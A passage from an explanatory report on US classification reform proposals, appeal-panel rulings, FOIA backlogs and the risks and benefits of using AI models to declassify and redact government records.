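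So Congress kept the parts that agencies could carry out without disclosing any secrets. Training staff could still improve the labels, but the 2009 order already required training on how to avoid overclassification. The Board reported in 2012 that many agencies' training programmes were deficient. Before the bill passed, the Pentagon funded a University of Maryland laboratory to review ways of automating declassification in anticipation of the bill's plan for new technology, according to NPEC, a think tank concerned with nuclear proliferation.

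### Changing what the guides protect

The Energy Department's 1995 review of its classification policies is the strongest precedent for changing the rules themselves. As part of Secretary Hazel O'Leary's Openness Initiative, 50 technical and subject experts recommended hundreds of specific changes, and the department adopted most of them in practice. The Federation of American Scientists credited the review with permanently shifting policy towards openness.

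The Federation gave three reasons for the review's success. The review took place inside the agency that wrote the guides, it made the agency's own staff responsible for reform, and it asked the public for suggestions and for comments on the draft recommendations. The Federation was campaigning for other agencies to copy the review, and it did not measure how many documents the review kept unclassified. It also acknowledged that such reviews can't stop deliberate abuse or settle every honest disagreement. They would do most to correct the systematic errors that broad guide entries cause, which are also the errors a model is most likely to copy.

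The 2009 order requires every agency to review its guides periodically. In one round of reviews, agencies cancelled 221 of 2,865 guides, about 8 per cent, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Officials can't use a cancelled guide for new decisions, but the number of cancellations is a poor measure of how much secrecy fell. Some of the cancelled guides may have been obsolete, and a single broad entry in a surviving guide could matter more than dozens of cancelled ones. Cancelling a guide also doesn't correct the labels officials have already created with it.

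The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency went further and began to require, for every original classification decision, a written justification, a description of the damage that disclosure would cause, and an unclassified paraphrase of the secret. ISOO called the resulting guidance a "best practice". These records would also give developers much better training material than a bare "withhold" label. A model could learn from the description of damage, and it could learn from the paraphrase how to release the general point while protecting the detail. Auditors could check whether the reasons were convincing.

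Officials can also challenge classification decisions from inside the government. They made hundreds of challenges in 2017, mostly in a few agencies, and 8 per cent succeeded. Each successful challenge produces a corrected label, but there are far too few of these to outweigh millions of copied markings unless agencies also correct the copies.

### Definitions, penalties and a levy

Lauren Harper's proposals for the Knight First Amendment Institute in September 2026 would rely on Congress instead of the agencies. Harper wants a task force led by ISOO to write a strict definition of "damage to the national security," which is now vague. The Classification Reform for Transparency Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in 2024, contained a similar idea. A narrower definition would affect every agency's guides and give a model that reads written rules a clearer test. But if the task force consisted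 of agencies that classify information, they might well agree on a definition broad enough to cover their current practices.

Harper also proposes financial penalties for senior leaders whose agencies habitually overclassify, and cash awards for staff who successfully challenge a classification in good faith. These would address the missing penalty for needless secrecy in the blame model. If an official still expected 99 units of harm from a leak, the harm they expected from needless secrecy would have to rise from 1 unit to about 25 to produce a 20 per cent cut-off. Fines on leaders would have this effect only if the leaders passed the pressure on to the people who mark documents.

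Penalties would also require a reliable measure of overclassification. Harper wants annual public audits with standard counts of classification decisions, which would restore the figures that ISOO stopped publishing after 2017. But a count doesn't show which decisions were wrong. An agency could reduce its count by sending fewer emails, so leaders' penalties should depend on independent reviews of sampled documents.

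Harper also proposed that every agency calculate what classification costs it and invest 10 per cent of that amount in declassification. In its 2020 report, the Board put the system's reported cost at $18.39 billion in fiscal year 2017, though it called the true total unknowable. A tenth of the reported cost would be about $1.8 billion a year. If agencies spent the money on more staff and software but kept the same guides, they would mostly produce the same labels faster. The money could change the labels if it paid for reviewers to black out single words instead of withholding whole documents, or for independent panels to reconsider old decisions.

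Harper would also let the National Archives declassify other agencies' 25-year-old records in its custody. This would change who makes the labels. An archivist would decide whether to release the CIA's paragraph in the port cable, and has less to fear from releasing it than the CIA does. But the archivist may not recognise a real secret, such as a detail that identifies a source.

### Appeal rulings as precedents

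The reform that has advanced furthest is ISOO's notice of 17 August 2026 on the appeals panel, ISCAP. Agencies already had to follow the panel's rulings. The notice specifies that they must update their classification and declassification guides to match, and apply the rulings to their own reviews and pending requests. They must also tell the panel about other pending appeals that a ruling might affect, and requesters may do the same. If a guide sets a fixed period of secrecy, the panel can still release the information sooner.

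Agencies will find it harder to ignore these duties. ISCAP's staff will ask them to confirm that they have made the changes, and ISOO's inspectors will check the guides during visits. The panel will also look for appeals that could settle a whole category of information at once, which could help clear its backlog.

The new guide entries would quickly affect models that use the guides as input, but not those trained on past decisions, because the notice doesn't require agencies to relabel old records or retrain their models. An agency could also write a narrow entry for a ruling. If the panel released a foreign official's remarks about an old port dispute, for example, the entry might cover only that port.

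Guides also include decisions to keep information secret. In September 2025, ISOO issued a notice on how agencies should write approved exemptions from automatic declassification into their guides. A model that follows the guides will apply those exemptions as consistently as it applies the panel's decisions to release information.

The proposals differ widely in how far they have got:

| Proposal | What it would mainly change | Position in late 2026 |
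|---|---|---|
| Two classification levels | Rules | Not adopted; three levels remain |
| Safe harbour for officials | Labels | Not part of the 2009 order, which still applies |
| Shared AI system under a lead official | Speed | No new executive order requires it |
| Connelly's engine | Speed | A research project; the State Department has its own model |
| Sensible Classification Act | Speed, and labels if training works | Original bill defunct; parts survived in the 2024 defence bill |
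| Periodic guide reviews | Rules, then labels | A standing duty under the 2009 order |
| Classification Reform for Transparency Act | Rules | Lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025 |
| Harper's penalties and rewards | Labels | A proposal for legislation |
| Harper's 10 per cent levy | Speed, and labels if it pays for better review | A proposal for legislation |
| ISCAP rulings in guides | Rules, then labels | In force since 17 August 2026 |

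### Could rivals' AI work out what remains secret?

All these reforms aim to release more documents. Klein gives the main security argument for caution, which is that rival states may use their own language models to infer secrets from what the United States publishes. Models keep improving, so a later model might infer more from a document that seems safe today, and an agency can't take back what it has released. AI could therefore make agencies more cautious about declassifying documents.

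Klein argues that the intelligence agencies would lose public trust, which they depend on for their powers, if they drastically cut what they release. He wants them instead to test proposed releases against this kind of inference and to consider redacting new documents differently. He also discusses a suggestion by William Colby, a former head of the CIA, to publish information that matters for political decisions and protect technical detail. Klein doubts that this distinction would last, because officials would be tempted to call difficult cases technical.

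He offers no experimental evidence of how well such inference works. Language models have become much more capable since he wrote in August 2024, so the danger may well be greater now. But it applies mainly to documents that contain, or are closely related to, a secret that still needs protecting, so it is a poor reason to keep a record of an old hotel booking classified. Like the mosaic theory, the argument could justify withholding almost anything if nobody has to show what a particular release would add.

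Agencies could test whether a document helps a model guess a secret. If it doesn't, the agency has less reason to withhold the document. Reviewers could then base their labels on a specific risk. If they instead withheld more of everything because of a general worry about what models might infer, the next model trained on their decisions would learn to withhold documents even on subjects where there was nothing to infer.

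### Searching for records and deciding what to withhold

The disagreement over AI in freedom of information law is mostly about which tasks to give it. *FOIA's Future* (Baron and Wilczek, 2026) argues that the case for using AI is "overwhelmingly clear". The National Archives holds 634 million White House emails and has opened less than 1 per cent of them, largely because archivists check by hand for personal and other exempt information. Under its current policy, emails from George W. Bush's White House that contain personal information will not all be open until 2084. The backlog of freedom of information requests across the government roughly tripled between 2012 and 2024.

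Much of the case for using AI on FOIA requests concerns finding records. According to the University of Maryland College of Information's *The Case For Applying AI to FOIA Processing*, keyword searches of very large collections return huge numbers of irrelevant documents and miss many relevant ones. Better searching doesn't change what an agency withholds, but Baron and Wilczek also want AI to help with redaction, and expect it eventually to connect every step from request to response.

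Adam Marshall's framework for the Knight First Amendment Institute separates these tasks by risk. He is comfortable with AI acknowledging requests, answering questions about their progress and removing duplicate documents, because mistakes there do little harm. He considers decisions at the core of the law high-risk and wants "red lines" in place before agencies automate them. Wrongful redactions are harder to correct than mistaken acknowledgements because the requester may never learn of the error.

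The two positions are compatible for searching, but whether they are compatible for redaction depends on what the model learns from. *AI Meets FOIA Law* (Coyle 2026) calls for a tool that identifies the exemption behind each redaction and keeps learning from new agency decisions and case law. The tool could learn opposite lessons from those two sources, because courts sometimes overturn agency decisions. Only a tiny percentage of requesters can afford to sue, as Baron and Wilczek note, so agency decisions would vastly outnumber court rulings in the training data, and developers would need to give the rulings priority.

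### Would faster review weaken the case for reform?

Backlogs are one of the best arguments for reducing secrecy, since every unnecessary secret eventually needs a reviewer. The Board relied on this argument when it called the system unsustainable. If software can clear the backlog, agencies can keep the same rules without two million reviewers.

Agencies have declassified old records in bulk before without reforming how they classify new ones. President Clinton's 1995 executive order set off what the Federation of American Scientists called an "avalanche" of declassification, but it left the scope of original classification unchanged, and officials went on creating new secrets under much the same standards. The order didn't involve AI, and it doesn't prove that the releases reduced the pressure for reform.

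Freedom of information officials now face the same choice of priorities. The final draft of the FOIA Advisory Committee's *Final Report and Recommendations* (2026) describes a backlog of more than 267,000 overdue requests and staff who are "drowning". The committee put better technology and staffing first and left comprehensive reform of the exemptions to a later committee. That is understandable given that the Education Department has lost 54 per cent of its freedom of information staff, but it means agencies will get any new tools before the exemptions change.

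Faster review can still do a lot of good even if the rules stay the same. Suppose software reviews a million old pages at an agency that releases half of what it reviews, and 30 per cent of the pages it withholds need no protection. The public gains 500,000 pages, while 150,000 harmless ones stay secret. At an agency that withholds only 2 per cent, as the State Department did for its 1998 cables, 6,000 harmless pages would stay secret at the same error rate. The case for automating before changing the rules is strong at the State Department but much weaker at the more secretive agency, where automation would also add 150,000 wrong labels to the next model's training data.

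Automation can also create pressure for reform because developers need consistent rules. The Air Force's Battering Ram tool checks classification guides for contradictions that people may have overlooked for years. Agencies would still have to decide which of two contradictory entries to keep, and a cautious official may choose the stricter one. Congress could counter this by funding automated review only if the guides undergo a public review, like the Energy Department's in 1995, before developers use them to train or instruct a model.
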